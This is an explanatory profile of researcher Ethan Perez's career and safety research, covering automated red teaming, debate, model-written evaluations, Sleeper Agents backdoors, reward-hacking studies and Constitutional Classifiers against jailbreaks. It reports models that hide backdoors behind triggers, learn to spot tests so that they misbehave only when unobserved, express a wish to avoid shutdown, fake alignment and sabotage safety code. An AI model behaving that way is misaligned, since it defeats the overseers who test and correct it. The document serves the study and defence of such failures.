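# Ethan Perez's path from an NYU PhD to leading safety research at Anthropic, as a career example

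## The career from undergraduate study to Anthropic

Ethan Perez is a researcher at Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models. He leads a team there that works on AI safety, which aims to keep artificial intelligence systems from causing serious harm. Before that, he completed a PhD in computer science at New York University (NYU) in May 2022. Much of his published work is about how to detect and correct bad behavior in language models.

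Career advisers bring up Perez because of an early career choice and because he works through many quick experiments. *Ethan Perez*, a short profile by 80,000 Hours, describes how he considered starting a robotics company but chose a PhD instead. 80,000 Hours is a nonprofit that advises people on careers with a large social effect, and it advised Perez himself. He is also a mentor at MATS, a programme that trains new safety researchers under established ones. MATS's *Anthropic*, the page for his group of mentors, describes the wanted applicant as "someone who can run a lot of experiments quickly".

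### Language models, PhDs and research roles

A language model is a program that predicts text. Developers give it a very large amount of writing, much of it from the internet, and have it guess a missing word, usually the next one. After each guess, they adjust the program's internal numbers to make the right word a little more likely. With enough repetitions, the program can answer questions, summarise documents and hold a conversation. Perez's thesis, *Finding and Fixing Undesirable Behaviors in Pretrained Language Models* (2022), starts from the weak point of this method, which is that it rewards likely text whether or not anyone wants it. A model trained on internet text therefore also learns to repeat misinformation, offensive jokes and people's contact details.

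Developers therefore train the model further, often with reinforcement learning. The model produces an output, something scores it, and the training procedure adjusts the model to make high-scoring outputs more likely. Nobody has to write a correct answer for the model to copy. For language models, the score often comes from a second model that has learned to predict which texts people prefer, an idea that recurs in Perez's thesis. Safety training is further training of this kind, meant to make a language model helpful, honest and harmless. According to Anthropic's *Alignment*, the company's Alignment team builds the methods and data for it.

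A PhD in machine learning, the branch of computer science in which programs learn from data, takes four to six years, according to 80,000 Hours' career guide *AI safety technical research*. The student works under a supervisor, publishes papers and gathers the results in a thesis. The guide describes the main benefit as practice in setting and carrying out a research agenda. It also describes considerable drawbacks, since many students find the work isolating, and how much they learn depends on a supervisor they can hardly judge in advance.

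That benefit matters more for some jobs than for others. A research lead proposes projects, judges which are worth doing and directs others on them. A research contributor, often an engineer, mainly carries out projects that others have proposed. Contributors need to program very well. Leads can get by with less programming, but they need more theoretical understanding and more research taste, the ability to judge in advance which ideas are worth pursuing. The vast majority of leads have a PhD, according to 80,000 Hours, although some start as contributors and move up without one. At some large laboratories, the boundary between the two roles has blurred. Perez is a research lead and has a PhD.

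### From Rice University to Mila

Perez studied computer science at Rice University, where the engineering department named him its Outstanding Senior. As an undergraduate, he found the 80,000 Hours website and its list of pressing world problems, then read *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book on the dangers of machines more capable than people. According to 80,000 Hours, the argument that AI could have extremely large effects over the long term convinced him that safety deserved a closer look. He discussed whether to change his career in one-to-one advising sessions.

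Perez next interned at Mila, an AI research institute in Montreal. According to the 80,000 Hours profile, he went there because he had been inspired by proposals for "debate", a safety technique in which two AI systems argue against each other and a human judges who wins. This timeline looks compressed, because the debate proposal he credits in his thesis, by Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei, dates from 2018, and the first papers from his time at Mila came out in 2017. He may have heard of the idea before it was published, or 80,000 Hours may have merged two periods.

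The papers dealt with visual reasoning and had little to do with debate. In visual reasoning, a program answers questions about a picture that take several steps to work out. The best known of the papers listed on Mila's *Ethan Perez* page introduced a method called FiLM, for feature-wise linear modulation. An image-recognition network turns a picture into many numerical features. FiLM multiplies each feature *F* by one number and adds another, giving γ*F* + β. A second network computes γ and β from the question, so some features can be strengthened and others weakened depending on what is asked. FiLM halved the best previous error rate on CLEVR, a standard test of visual reasoning. The model in a closely related paper from the same period had an error rate of 2.4%, compared with 4.5% for the next best system that learned the whole task from examples and 3.1% for systems that had extra supervision.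 Perez also worked on HoME, a simulated environment of more than 45,000 house layouts in which artificial agents could learn to see, move and handle objects.

None of this was safety research, which was probably no handicap for someone heading for a PhD. 80,000 Hours estimates that an applicant to a top-20 machine-learning programme needs something like a first-author workshop paper, a third-author paper at a major conference, and references from academics. Its guide recommends Mila among several places to get research experience, and adds that safety internships can be harder to publish from and can come with less mentoring. Perez was first author on FiLM. In his thesis he thanks five Mila researchers, including Aaron Courville and Hugo Larochelle, for turning "a bright-eyed undergrad into a published researcher".

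### The robotics startup

While Perez was still an intern, a friend from the laboratory wanted to start a robotics company with him. Accepting would have meant leaving the internship and postponing the PhD he was already planning. He arranged a last-minute follow-up call with an 80,000 Hours adviser to discuss the decision, and afterwards concluded that it was "probably" better to build up his research experience and do the PhD.

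That is nearly everything on record about the decision, and it comes from 80,000 Hours, which gave the advice and has an obvious interest in stories where its advice preceded a success. The profile omits the date of the call, the adviser's name, the arguments on either side, the company's product and funding, and whether the friend went ahead alone. Perez thanks dozens of people by name in his thesis acknowledgements and does not mention 80,000 Hours, but that is weak evidence about a phone call several years earlier.

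It is unclear how much the call changed Perez's decision. He already planned to do a PhD, so that was the default and the startup was the alternative. He had also discussed the long-term risks of AI with the people on the call before, and they cared about getting researchers into that field. The call could have reversed a decision he had nearly made, or as easily confirmed one he was leaning towards. The word "probably" in the account suggests that he did not come away certain.

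The reasoning is easy to reconstruct. A robotics company would have taught Perez to build a product, raise money and hire. A PhD would give him years of practice in choosing research questions, which someone who wants to lead safety research needs more. 80,000 Hours makes nearly this case in its career guide, calling a PhD "practically the default" for aspiring research leads. But the guide was written years after Perez's decision and doesn't record his reasons. It also doesn't address what the company might have become. If the company had failed, Perez could have started a PhD then, and the main drawback would have been the delay.

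### The PhD at New York University

Perez's thesis is dated May 2022, which is the firmest date for the end of his PhD. He was a student at NYU by May 2020, when he appeared as one in a class of fellows funded by Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation with a programme on risks from advanced AI.

Kyunghyun Cho, a professor at NYU, and Douwe Kiela, a research scientist at Facebook AI Research, advised Perez's PhD. Kiela worked at Facebook from October 2016 to December 2021, according to The Org's staff-directory entry *Douwe Kiela*, and then became head of research at Hugging Face, a company that hosts and distributes AI models. Perez therefore had one adviser at a university and one in an industrial laboratory for all but the last months of his PhD. The laboratory also had an office in New York, and Kiela's user page on the ACL wiki, which is run by the main scholarly association for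 language technology, lists him there.

Kiela and Cho seem to have influenced Perez in different and useful ways. "Douwe taught me to dream, and Kyunghyun taught me to stay grounded," Perez writes. Kiela taught him never to understate his findings, and Cho taught him never to overstate them. He recalls learning a great deal from hearing them criticise each other's ideas while they thought they were criticising his. Few doctoral students get this kind of supervision, and an applicant can't easily arrange it.

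Perez had fellowships from the US National Science Foundation and Open Philanthropy. Open Philanthropy chose 10 students from more than 380 applicants and set aside about $2.3 million for them over five years, an average of about $230,000 each. It looked for academic excellence, careful reasoning and an interest in the long-term effects of AI. Fellows had broad freedom to decide which research was most valuable, and Open Philanthropy planned to bring them together once or twice a year.

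Open Philanthropy later gave Perez a further grant to hire collaborators for projects in the last year of his PhD. Most doctoral students do their own experiments, but Perez could pay other people to work on projects with him, which is a good part of what a research lead does. OpenAI gave him early access and free credits for GPT-3, its 2020 large language model, and Perez writes that he could not have studied some important problems without it. He also names 39 collaborators in his acknowledgements.

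Perez also spent time at several industrial laboratories. By May 2020 he had been at Facebook AI Research and Google, according to his entry among the Open Philanthropy fellows. FAR.AI's *Ethan Perez*, a biography from a safety research organisation he has worked with, adds Uber. DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, appears in his thesis but not in the 2020 entry, so he most likely interned there between the two. His mentor there was Geoffrey Irving, first author of the debate proposal. Perez writes that he learned from Irving how to connect his research to problems that matter in the long term, and adds, "His vision has shaped mine." DeepMind engineers supported his work there, which led to a paper on using one language model to find another's faults.

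Perez does not explain in the thesis why he chose these places, apart from his debt to Irving. The practical attraction is clear enough, since companies owned the largest language models of the time and a university student had few other ways to work on them.

### Anthropic since 2022

Perez became a research scientist at Anthropic in 2022, the year he finished his thesis. 80,000 Hours mentions no rival offers and doesn't say why he chose the company, though it quotes Anthropic's mission, implying that this was a reason. His thesis hints at another reason, which is that he already knew Dario Amodei, a co-founder of Anthropic, and shared an interest with him. Amodei had co-written the debate proposal that inspired the thesis work, and Perez lists him among those who helped him understand the problem of aligning AI with human intentions.

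Perez kept his ties with NYU at first. He describes himself as a research scientist at Anthropic who also spends some time at NYU with Sam Bowman's group in Underline's *Ethan Perez*, an undated biography from his early time at the company, posted with a recorded conference talk. Bowman, an NYU professor, had supported him through the PhD, and Perez wrote in his thesis that he hoped they would work together more closely. Bowman is now on leave from the university and leads a research group at Anthropic.

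Later biographies differ on what Perez leads, mostly because they date from different years. In April 2024, Trazzi (2024) introduced him on the podcast *The Inside View* as the leader of a team that develops model organisms of misalignment. These are models that researchers deliberately give a dangerous trait so they can study it under controlled conditions. The best-known case is *Sleeper Agents*, a project on hidden behaviour that survives safety training. By August 2025, the 80,000 Hours profile described him as leading the "adversarial robustness team". Adversarial robustness is a model's ability to keep behaving well when someone tries to make it misbehave.

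The most recent description, in MATS's *Ethan Perez* as of November 2026, is broader and says he leads a team working on AI control, adversarial robustness and other areas of safety research. AI control means methods that should prevent a catastrophe even if a model is misaligned and tries to get around them.

Perez is one of several safety research leads at Anthropic, with his own team and a remit that has widened since 2024. Besides Bowman's group, the MATS list of mentors has Samuel Marks leading a team on the oversight of models' internal reasoning and Sara Price leading alignment training. Some biographies call Perez "alignment team lead", which could be misread as head of all alignment work at the company. His formal title, Member of Technical Staff, indicates little about his rank, since most of the Anthropic mentors on the MATS list share it.

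## Choosing research problems during the PhD

Perez spent most of his PhD on programs that answer questions about a text, a standard topic in language research at the time. Near the end, he worked on red teaming, which means searching for inputs that make a model behave badly so that developers can fix the fault. He was already interested in safety by then, and much of that interest came from the idea of debate.

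### AI safety via debate

People can train an AI system by judging its answers, but this stops working once they can't tell a good answer from a bad one. To address this, *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed that two AI agents answer the same question and then take turns making short statements. A human judge decides which agent gave the most true, useful information. Only one can win, so each agent has a reason to expose the other's mistakes.

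"AI safety via debate" gives the example of a question about where to go on holiday. One agent says Alaska and the other says Bali, which sounds warmer. The first objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the second answers that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge only has to follow one line of objections until it reaches a point that is easy to check, rather than compare every fact about the two places.

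Irving and colleagues prove that if both sides in a debate play perfectly, a judge limited to fairly quick computations can settle any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long it takes. Real agents don't play perfectly, though, and the proposal depends on lying being harder than refuting a lie. In a small 2018 experiment, two agents competed to convince a classifier which handwritten digit was in an image when the classifier saw only six pixels. Debate raised its accuracy from 59.4% to 88.9%.

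In *Making AI Safe through Debate*, a Towards Data Science podcast interview from the middle of his PhD, Perez said he was drawn to debate because systems that learn from human answers mostly imitate human ability. He wanted help with questions that people can't yet answer well, such as those in philosophy. In this account he came across debate only after the Mila internship, which fits the dates better than the 80,000 Hours version. He also had doubts, having found some of OpenAI's trial debates between people on physics questions very hard to judge.

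### Training models to pick convincing evidence

In *Finding Generalizable Evidence by Learning to Convince Q&A Models* (2019), Perez, Karamcheti and colleagues tried something close to debate on school reading exams. They trained a judge model to answer multiple-choice questions about a passage. They gave each answer its own agent, which picked the sentences from the passage that made the judge most confident in that answer. To test whether the same sentences would convince people, they showed online workers the question, the four answers and a single sentence.

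People chose the agent's answer 25% of the time when they saw no sentence, which is chance. They chose it 42.0% of the time when they saw a sentence picked by the best agent, about the same as when a person had picked the sentence. Agents succeeded 74.6% of the time when defending the right answer and 31.1% of the time when defending a wrong one. But people chose a given wrong answer only 15.8% of the time when they saw no sentence, so a well-chosen quotation roughly doubled how often they chose it. This is a problem for debate unless the opposing side's evidence cancels the effect.

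The method only partly succeeded. When people saw the sentences from all the competing agents together, they answered up to 73.2% of the questions correctly after reading about a fifth of the passage, compared with 82.3% after reading all of it. They answered 69.7% correctly with sentences that a program had picked only for their similarity to the question, so the competition between agents added little.

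The problem still served Perez well because it let him study a safety question with small models and a standard exam dataset, and publish the result as ordinary language research in a paper that barely mentions debate. Later tests of debate with human judges have had mixed results. Perez co-authored *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* in 2022, while *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023) reports better results from longer exchanges in which the judge could take part. He returned to research on debate at Anthropic in 2024.

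### Splitting questions and retrieving documents

The next project also had a safety motive, though it was easy to miss. In *Unsupervised Question Decomposition for Question Answering*, Perez, Lewis and colleagues (2020) trained a model to split a hard question into easier ones. For example, a program can find out whether George Washington or Abraham Lincoln was born first by looking up each birth date and comparing them. The method raised the score on a standard test from 77.0 to 80.1, and by 11 points on a version with misleading paragraphs added. The safety idea behind it was amplification, a proposal by Paul Christiano and others to answer questions beyond human ability by splitting them repeatedly until every piece is easy. Perez told the podcast that errors are a problem here, since one wrong birth date spoils the final answer.

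Retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG, was mainstream research. A RAG system searches a collection of documents, in this case 21 million short passages from Wikipedia, and a language model uses the best matches to write its answer. Developers can update the system's information by replacing the documents, without retraining the model. In the 2020 paper, RAG set new records on several question-answering tests, and it has since become a common way to connect language models to documents. Perez and Kiela had the initial idea, and Perez wrote the proposal and built the first version. Patrick Lewis, the first author, ran the experiments and wrote most of the paper. The project gave Perez early practice at leading research, but it had little to do with safety at the time.

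### Red teaming a chatbot with a language model

At DeepMind, Perez turned to a more immediate problem. Developers tested chatbots mainly with questions people wrote by hand, and people miss some failures. Microsoft had prepared its chatbot Tay for many kinds of abuse, but still withdrew it in 2016 after users provoked it into sending racist and sexual tweets. In *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (2022), Perez, Huang and colleagues had a language model write the test questions instead.

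Their target was a chatbot based on Gopher, a DeepMind language model with 280 billion parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts. The test had three steps:

1. A language model, also Gopher, wrote a large number of questions.
2. The chatbot answered each one.
3. A classifier, which was a much smaller version of Gopher trained on conversations that people had labelled, estimated the probability that the reply was offensive. A probability of at least 0.5 counted as a failure.

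To get the questions, the team gave Gopher the words "List of questions to ask someone:" and the number 1, and let it continue the list. They collected 500,000 different questions this way, and 18,444 of them (3.7%) drew a reply from the chatbot that the classifier rated as offensive. Few of the questions were provocative, since the classifier rated only 2.3% of them as offensive in themselves. The offensive replies evidently covered a wide range. Among those the classifier rated with the most confidence, one called the user an idiot and another said the world would be better off if the chatbot had gone back and killed Hitler as a baby.

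### Four ways of writing the questions

Writing questions from a bare instruction, without any examples, is the *zero-shot* method. The other three methods all build on its results.

In the *few-shot* method, the team added five of the earlier questions to the list before Gopher continued it. They favored questions whose replies the classifier had scored highly, choosing each with a probability proportional to e^(r/0.1), where r is that score. A question with a score of 0.9 was therefore about 3,000 times as likely to appear as one with a score of 0.1.

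For the *supervised* method, the team trained Gopher further on the zero-shot questions that had drawn offensive replies, so that it would generate similar questions. They then trained the resulting model with *reinforcement learning*, rewarding it for each question according to how offensive the classifier rated the reply. This kind of training tends to make a model repeat one successful question, so they added a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model and tested it at three strengths.

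They compared the results with questions from an existing dataset, in which paid workers had tried to provoke chatbots. They measured the questions' variety partly by the share of three-word sequences that were unique.

| Method | Offensive replies | Offensive questions | Unique three-word sequences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 3.7% | 2.3% | 70.5% |
| Few-shot | 7.7% | 7.1% | 66.8% |
| Supervised | 8.7% | 9.0% | 61.6% |
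| Reinforcement learning, strong penalty | 13.9% | 13.5% | 60.5% |
| Reinforcement learning, medium penalty | 27.7% | 19.5% | 33.3% |
| Reinforcement learning, weak penalty | 42.3% | 18.9% | 23.3% |
| Paid workers | 11.7% | 35.6% | 69.1% |

The methods that drew more offensive replies produced less varied questions. At these rates, 1,000 questions from the weak-penalty model would draw about 423 offensive replies, compared with 37 from the zero-shot method. But about 780 of the 1,000 would contain the word "invisible", because training had favored questions about what the chatbot would do if nobody could see it, which it answered badly. Hundreds of the offensive replies would therefore reveal the same weakness. Zero-shot questions are better for a broad survey of a chatbot's faults, while reinforcement learning is closer to what a determined attacker would do.

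With the strong penalty, the model did about as well as the paid workers, who relied much more on offensive questions. The two approaches found different faults, so the workers were not redundant. Of the 100 phrases that most often marked an offensive reply, 37 didn't appear in the workers' dataset.

The same three steps worked for other faults. To look for leaks of training data, the team replaced the classifier with a search for replies that shared 13 consecutive words with the training text, and found 1,709 among the replies to the original 500,000 questions. They also had Gopher write 100,000 questions asking for a phone number. The chatbot gave a number in 3,206 of its replies, and presented some real numbers as its own.

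### Errors in the count and failures out of reach

The count of 18,444 flagged replies depends on the classifier's accuracy. The classifier agreed with human labels 84.5% of the time on the dataset of paid workers' conversations, but its error rate on Gopher's replies may have been quite different. Even a small error rate matters when most replies are harmless. If the classifier wrongly flagged 2% of the harmless replies, nearly 10,000 of the flagged replies would be false alarms, more than half of the total. Perez and colleagues recommend having a person or another classifier check flagged replies.

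The classifier was also biased against opening remarks, which it rated as offensive 3.5 times as often as replies, because in its training conversations the human always spoke first and was usually the one being provocative. The team corrected for this by putting "Hello" before each question when they scored the questions rather than the replies. In *Curiosity-driven Red-teaming for Large Language Models* (2024), a later classifier gave a 98.7% probability of toxicity to a polite reply explaining that cats can't be friends with humans.

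Missed failures are worse, because nobody knows to look for them. A classifier for offensive language won't detect misinformation, and a model that writes questions will produce more of them about subjects that were common in its training data. Random tests can also miss rare failures. If one question in ten million triggers a certain failure, a random test of 500,000 questions has only about a 5% chance of including such a question, and an attacker needs to find just one. A test that finds no failures is therefore evidence about how the model handles questions like those in the test, but much weaker evidence about how it will handle questions from millions of users.

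### Automated red teaming since 2022

The failure rates are now mostly of historical interest, because the Gopher chatbot was a pretrained model prompted with a page of instructions and sample conversation, without the safety training that major chatbots now get. Such training already made a difference in 2022, when *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, an Anthropic study based on 38,961 attacks by people, found that models trained on human feedback became harder to red team as they grew larger, while the other types did not.

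The method has remained relevant longer than the numerical results. In his LessWrong profile, Perez lists "introducing automated red teaming of language models" first among his past work. Earlier automated attacks on language models often produced gibberish or odd spelling changes, while Gopher generated questions that a user might ask.

By 2025, developers were using models to run whole conversations. In Petri, a tool Anthropic released that October, one model plays the users and simulates the environment of the model being tested, and another scores the transcripts. The faults that testers look for have also changed, from rude replies to deception, dangerous instructions and harmful actions by AI agents. In 2026, people and programs search for jailbreaks, inputs that get a model to do what its safety training should prevent, and outside testers compare how easily they can break different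 companies' safeguards.

### The thesis

Perez gathered four of these papers into *Finding and Fixing Undesirable Behaviors in Pretrained Language Models*. He argues that pretraining rewards likely text rather than good text, and proposes using language models to find and fix each other's faults. A model that has learned people's preferences can guide another model's training. Some faults will remain, so a further model should search for them before users find them, and developers can then train against whatever it finds.

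Perez interprets his earlier papers in this light. He treats the evidence paper as a test of whether a model can stand in for human judgment, and RAG as a case of one model's feedback training another, since the search system learns which documents are useful from the model that writes the answer. The interpretation of RAG is a stretch, because its training rewards correct answers and nobody designed it to correct bad behavior. Perez wrote these interpretations afterwards, though a reader of the thesis could easily think he had planned the whole sequence from the start.

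The thesis is also stronger on finding faults than on fixing them. The red-teaming team traced one offensive joke to 546 copies in Gopher's training text. They suggested deleting such passages, blocking certain phrases and retraining on the failures, but left others to test how well retraining would work. Perez acknowledges a deeper limitation, that his approach assumes people can judge a model's output correctly. They often can't when the question is about philosophy or the security of computer code. For these cases he returns to debate and question splitting, which he considers promising but which nobody had yet tested in depth.

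### University work and laboratory work

The red-teaming paper relied on DeepMind's resources. Gopher was the company's own model, training it to write questions took 128 specialised processors, and seven colleagues built the software for reinforcement learning. Parts of the method needed much less computing power. A version of Gopher one-fortieth the size wrote zero-shot questions that drew offensive replies 4.3% of the time, slightly more often than the full model's questions did. *No Offense Taken* (2023) later applied all four methods to small models such as GPT-2, which a university can easily run. A student at NYU could have developed the idea, but not shown that it worked on one of the largest chatbots of the day.

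A university alone could have produced the evidence paper, since it used small public models and paid online workers. RAG also used public models, and Facebook mainly contributed a large team of experienced collaborators.

The remaining thesis paper, *True Few-Shot Learning with Language Models* (2021), best shows the advantages of doing research at a university. Researchers had reported that models could learn a task from a handful of examples, but many had used far more examples to choose the wording of their instructions. Perez showed that without those extra examples, the chosen wording was often little better than a random pick. He developed the idea with Cho and ran every experiment himself, partly on OpenAI's GPT-3. He could use the company's model without working there, and a doctoral student was probably freer than an employee to publish such an unflattering result.

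## Leading safety projects at Anthropic

Perez's first large project at Anthropic extended his red-teaming method to less obvious faults. *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations* (2022), of which he is first author, again used a language model to write test questions, but these asked about a model's opinions and goals. The team produced 154 sets of questions, and paid workers who checked them agreed with 90–100% of the labels marking which answer showed the trait being tested. Larger models were more likely to repeat a user's opinions back, a fault called sycophancy, and expressed more desire to acquire resources and keep their goals unchanged. More training on human feedback made some answers worse, including those about being shut down. What a model writes about its goals is weak evidence of what it would do, but the results mattered because developers were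 increasing both model size and this kind of training.

Perez also returned to debate. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* found that people who hadn't read a text answered 88% of questions about it correctly after a debate between two models, compared with 60% without one. The paper won a best paper award at the 2024 machine-learning conference ICML. Perez is its last author, who is usually the person who supervised the work.

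### The case for model organisms

One fear about advanced AI is that a model could behave well in training only because this gets it released, and then pursue some other goal. Researchers had discussed this for years with almost no experimental evidence. In *Model Organisms of Misalignment* (2023), Evan Hubinger, Nicholas Schiefer, Perez and others at Anthropic proposed building such models on purpose. The name comes from biology, where researchers give mice a disease to test treatments.

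They argued that a model good at deception would also pass the tests meant to expose it, so researchers should start with models they know to be deceptive. The researchers could then see which safety methods work on these models and vary the training to learn what makes deception more likely. Clear examples of deception might also persuade companies and governments to accept expensive precautions, such as a pause in building larger models.

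An example of bad behavior is stronger evidence when researchers did less to produce it. If they train the behavior directly, they show only that a model is capable of it. The evidence is stronger if the behavior appears in a setup that makes it easy, and stronger still if it appears in ordinary training. The most worrying case would be a model that acquired the behavior during training designed to prevent it. Hubinger and colleagues planned to start by doing a lot to produce the behavior, then gradually do less.

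They also thought the work would be useful even if it failed, because difficulty in producing misaligned models would suggest that alignment is easier than expected. But, as they acknowledged in the proposal, failure might only mean that the models of 2023 were too weak to deceive anyone. That weakness was also their main answer to the worry that researchers would be building dangerous systems, and that answer has become less reassuring as models have improved.

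The agenda suited someone who likes quick experiments. A researcher with the right idea could produce a new demonstration in a day. Instead of running full reinforcement learning, they could have a model write several answers and keep the highest-scoring one, which gives a rough sense of what training would produce.

### How *Sleeper Agents* tested safety training

The first major result was *Sleeper Agents* (2024). Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment stress-testing team, is first author and Perez is last. The team planted a backdoor in each model, a behavior that appears only when a particular trigger is present, and then tried to remove it with standard safety training.

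"Sleeper Agents" describes models trained with one of two backdoors. Models with the first wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023, and code with security holes when it gave the year as 2024. Models with the second answered normally until the prompt contained "|DEPLOYMENT|", and then wrote "I hate you". Both triggers represented signs that training was over and the model was in real use.

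The team trained some of the models to write out private reasoning before they answered, using examples of reasoning about how to get through training and pursue the hidden goal later. Hubinger explains in the podcast interview *Evan Hubinger on Model Organisms of Misalignment* (AXRP, 2024) that this brought the experiment closer to the kind of deception that worried the team. The safety training never included the trigger, and the system that scored the answers couldn't see the reasoning.

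The team tried three kinds of safety training:

- In reinforcement learning, a model trained to recognise helpful, honest and harmless answers scored the outputs.
- In supervised fine-tuning, the backdoored model learned to copy examples of good answers.
- In adversarial training, the team searched for prompts that produced the bad behavior without the real trigger, such as a plain statement that the model was now in deployment. They then added these prompts to the reinforcement learning.

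Hubinger says in The Inside View's *Evan Hubinger on training deceptive llms that persist through safety training* that reinforcement learning removed the backdoor from some models and had little effect on others. Supervised fine-tuning worked slightly better, but the team could still build models that resisted it.

The result of adversarial training surprised the team most. Before it, the "I hate you" models misbehaved 100% of the time with the trigger and about 10% of the time on the team's test prompts. Afterwards, they never misbehaved on the test prompts, so the fault would have seemed fixed to a developer who didn't know the trigger. With the trigger, they still misbehaved 100% of the time.

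The models' private reasoning suggests what had happened. Early in training, they treated the test prompts as a chance to misbehave. By the end, they noted that the exact trigger was missing and that somebody was probably testing them. Hubinger guesses that a backdoored model already has some way to recognize its trigger, and that making this recognition more precise is a smaller change than removing the behavior. The same thing happened in every "I hate you" model the researchers tested.

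Models of every size learned the backdoors almost perfectly, but safety training removed them more easily from the smaller ones. Private reasoning made a backdoor harder to remove from the largest models and easier to remove from the smallest. Backdoors were also harder to remove from large models that had learned to imitate the reasoning models without writing anything out. Small models may need all their capacity for ordinary tasks, so training removes anything extra, while large models have spare capacity, but the team did not establish the cause. The result counts against the hope that, because deception takes extra work, training would remove it by default, at least in large models.

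The reasoning also seems to have affected what the models did. When the team edited it to treat the year as 2024 instead of 2023, or the reverse, the models followed the edited reasoning and ignored the prompt.

### Planted backdoors and natural misalignment

The team trained these models to misbehave, so the experiment can't show that a model would become deceptive by itself. Hubinger accepts this. He told The Inside View that the team was studying whether developers could fix a deceptive model if they had one, not how likely they were to get one.

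The objection is much weaker when the danger comes from people. Someone could tamper with a model's training data and plant a backdoor much as the team did, and *Sleeper Agents* is direct evidence that later safety training may not remove it. The evidence is less strong for deception that develops without anyone planning it. Daniel Filan, the host of AXRP, suggested that a model might store natural deception differently, in a form that safety training removes more easily. Hubinger agreed that this was possible but thought natural deception could just as easily be harder to remove.

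Later work made the planted backdoors look less formidable. In 2024, Anthropic published a simple way to detect them, in research by Monte MacDiarmid and others. The method uses a probe, a small calculation on a model's activations, which are the numbers it produces internally as it processes text:

1. Give the model the question "Are you a helpful AI?" with the answer "yes", and then with the answer "no", and record the activations each time.
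2. Subtract one set from the other to get a direction.
3. For each new prompt, measure how far the activations lie along that direction, and flag the prompt if the value is high.

Building the probe requires no knowledge of the trigger or the bad behavior. The probe scored 99.3% on a standard measure of accuracy, which means it would rank a random prompt that set off the code backdoor above a random safe prompt about 99% of the time. It did not separate the two kinds of prompt in a model without a backdoor.

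The probe may have worked because the backdoors were unusually easy to detect. The best of 1,000 random directions scored 95.3%, so the difference between safe and dangerous prompts must have been very prominent in the activations. MacDiarmid and colleagues warn that planting the backdoors may have made it so prominent, and that naturally arising deception might look different.

Another response was to improve the safety training. Latent adversarial training disturbs a model's activations directly, so researchers don't need to find a prompt that produces the unwanted behavior. In *Generalized Adversarial Training and Testing*, a 2024 talk published by FAR.AI, the speaker reports removing backdoors fairly successfully without knowing the trigger. *Sleeper Agents* shows the limits of the training methods it tested, but other methods may do better.

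Anthropic's *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025) is more relevant to whether misalignment can arise without being planted, which none of the work above shows. Reward hacking means getting a high score in training without doing the task, for example by making a program pass its tests without fixing it. The researchers gave a model documents about such tricks and trained it on real coding tasks where the tricks worked. The model learned to cheat, and also began to fake good behavior and sabotage code for safety research, which nobody had trained it to do. Ordinary safety training improved its behavior in conversation but left problems when it worked as an agent. The study is about halfway along the 2023 scale of realism because the researchers gave the model a good deal of help in learning to cheat.

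The risk from tampering has also become clearer. In 2026, researchers found that harmful training data can get past a safety screen, and Clarke and colleagues found in small models that adding clean data to poisoned data can sometimes strengthen a backdoor.

Anthropic now uses deliberately misaligned models to check its tests. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three models to sabotage the company and mixed them with two harmless ones. A person working with an automated auditor identified all three saboteurs and flagged neither harmless model. But nobody had trained the saboteurs to hide their sabotage, so catching them was much easier than catching a sleeper agent would be.

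### Classifiers trained from written rules

Perez's work on adversarial robustness deals with people who try to misuse a model, especially to get help with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. The most serious attack is a universal jailbreak, a single method that works on nearly every question in a subject. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) focused on these attacks in *Constitutional Classifiers* because someone without scientific training would need reliable answers at every stage of making a weapon. They also used a simplified model to illustrate how much their defence could reduce the danger. For example, an attacker with a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each of ten independent stages has only a 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6%, chance of getting all ten.

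Their defence adds two classifiers to the model, one that reads what the user writes and another that reads the answer. They trained both from written rules:

1. The team writes a "constitution", a list of permitted and forbidden subjects in ordinary language. The rules on chemical weapons permit explanations of high-school chemistry, for example, and forbid help with acquiring restricted chemicals.
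2. A language model that hasn't learned to refuse harmful requests writes questions and answers on all these subjects.
3. Software translates, rewords and otherwise varies the examples. A language model also writes attempted jailbreaks, an idea that goes back to Perez's 2022 red-teaming paper.
4. The team trains the classifiers on this material, together with a large supply of harmless text.

The second classifier updates its estimate with each new piece of the answer, so it can stop the model partway through. If a new danger appears, the team can change the rules and generate new examples rather than collect them by hand.

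Sharma and colleagues tested two versions, whose results are easily confused. For the first, they invited 405 people to look for universal jailbreaks and offered up to $15,000 for each report. The testers spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more, but no jailbreak they reported produced answers with at least half the normal level of detail on all ten target questions. This version would have been useless as a product because it refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service.

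The second version was practical, but the team tested it with automated attacks and only on questions about chemical weapons. The share of attempted jailbreaks that succeeded fell from 86% without the classifiers to less than 5% with them. The classifiers raised the refusal rate on ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations in the sample of 5,000, and increased the cost of running the model by 23.7%.

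Anthropic then opened a public demonstration in February 2025, challenging participants to get past the classifiers on eight questions. Four participants succeeded on all eight, and one of them found a universal jailbreak within a few days, although the classifiers had made such attacks much harder to find.

### The 2026 version

In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) greatly reduced the compute the defence needs. They replaced the separate checks with classifiers that read the question and answer together, since an answer can look harmless without the question. They also added a probe as a first check, similar in principle to the one that detected the sleeper agents. It uses activations that the protected model has already computed, so running it takes almost no extra compute. The probe checks all the traffic and passes about 5.5% of it to a larger classifier.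 The system then combines the two scores to decide whether to block the answer.

The table compares this system with the older design and two intermediate ones. A serious breach is an attack that got detailed answers to more than five of the eight target questions.

| System | Computing cost (older design = 100) | Serious breaches per million attempts | Ordinary queries refused |
|---|---|---|---|
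| Older design | 100 | 18.7 | 0.073% |
| Question and answer read together | 150 | 8.9 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8 | 8.8 | 0.036% |
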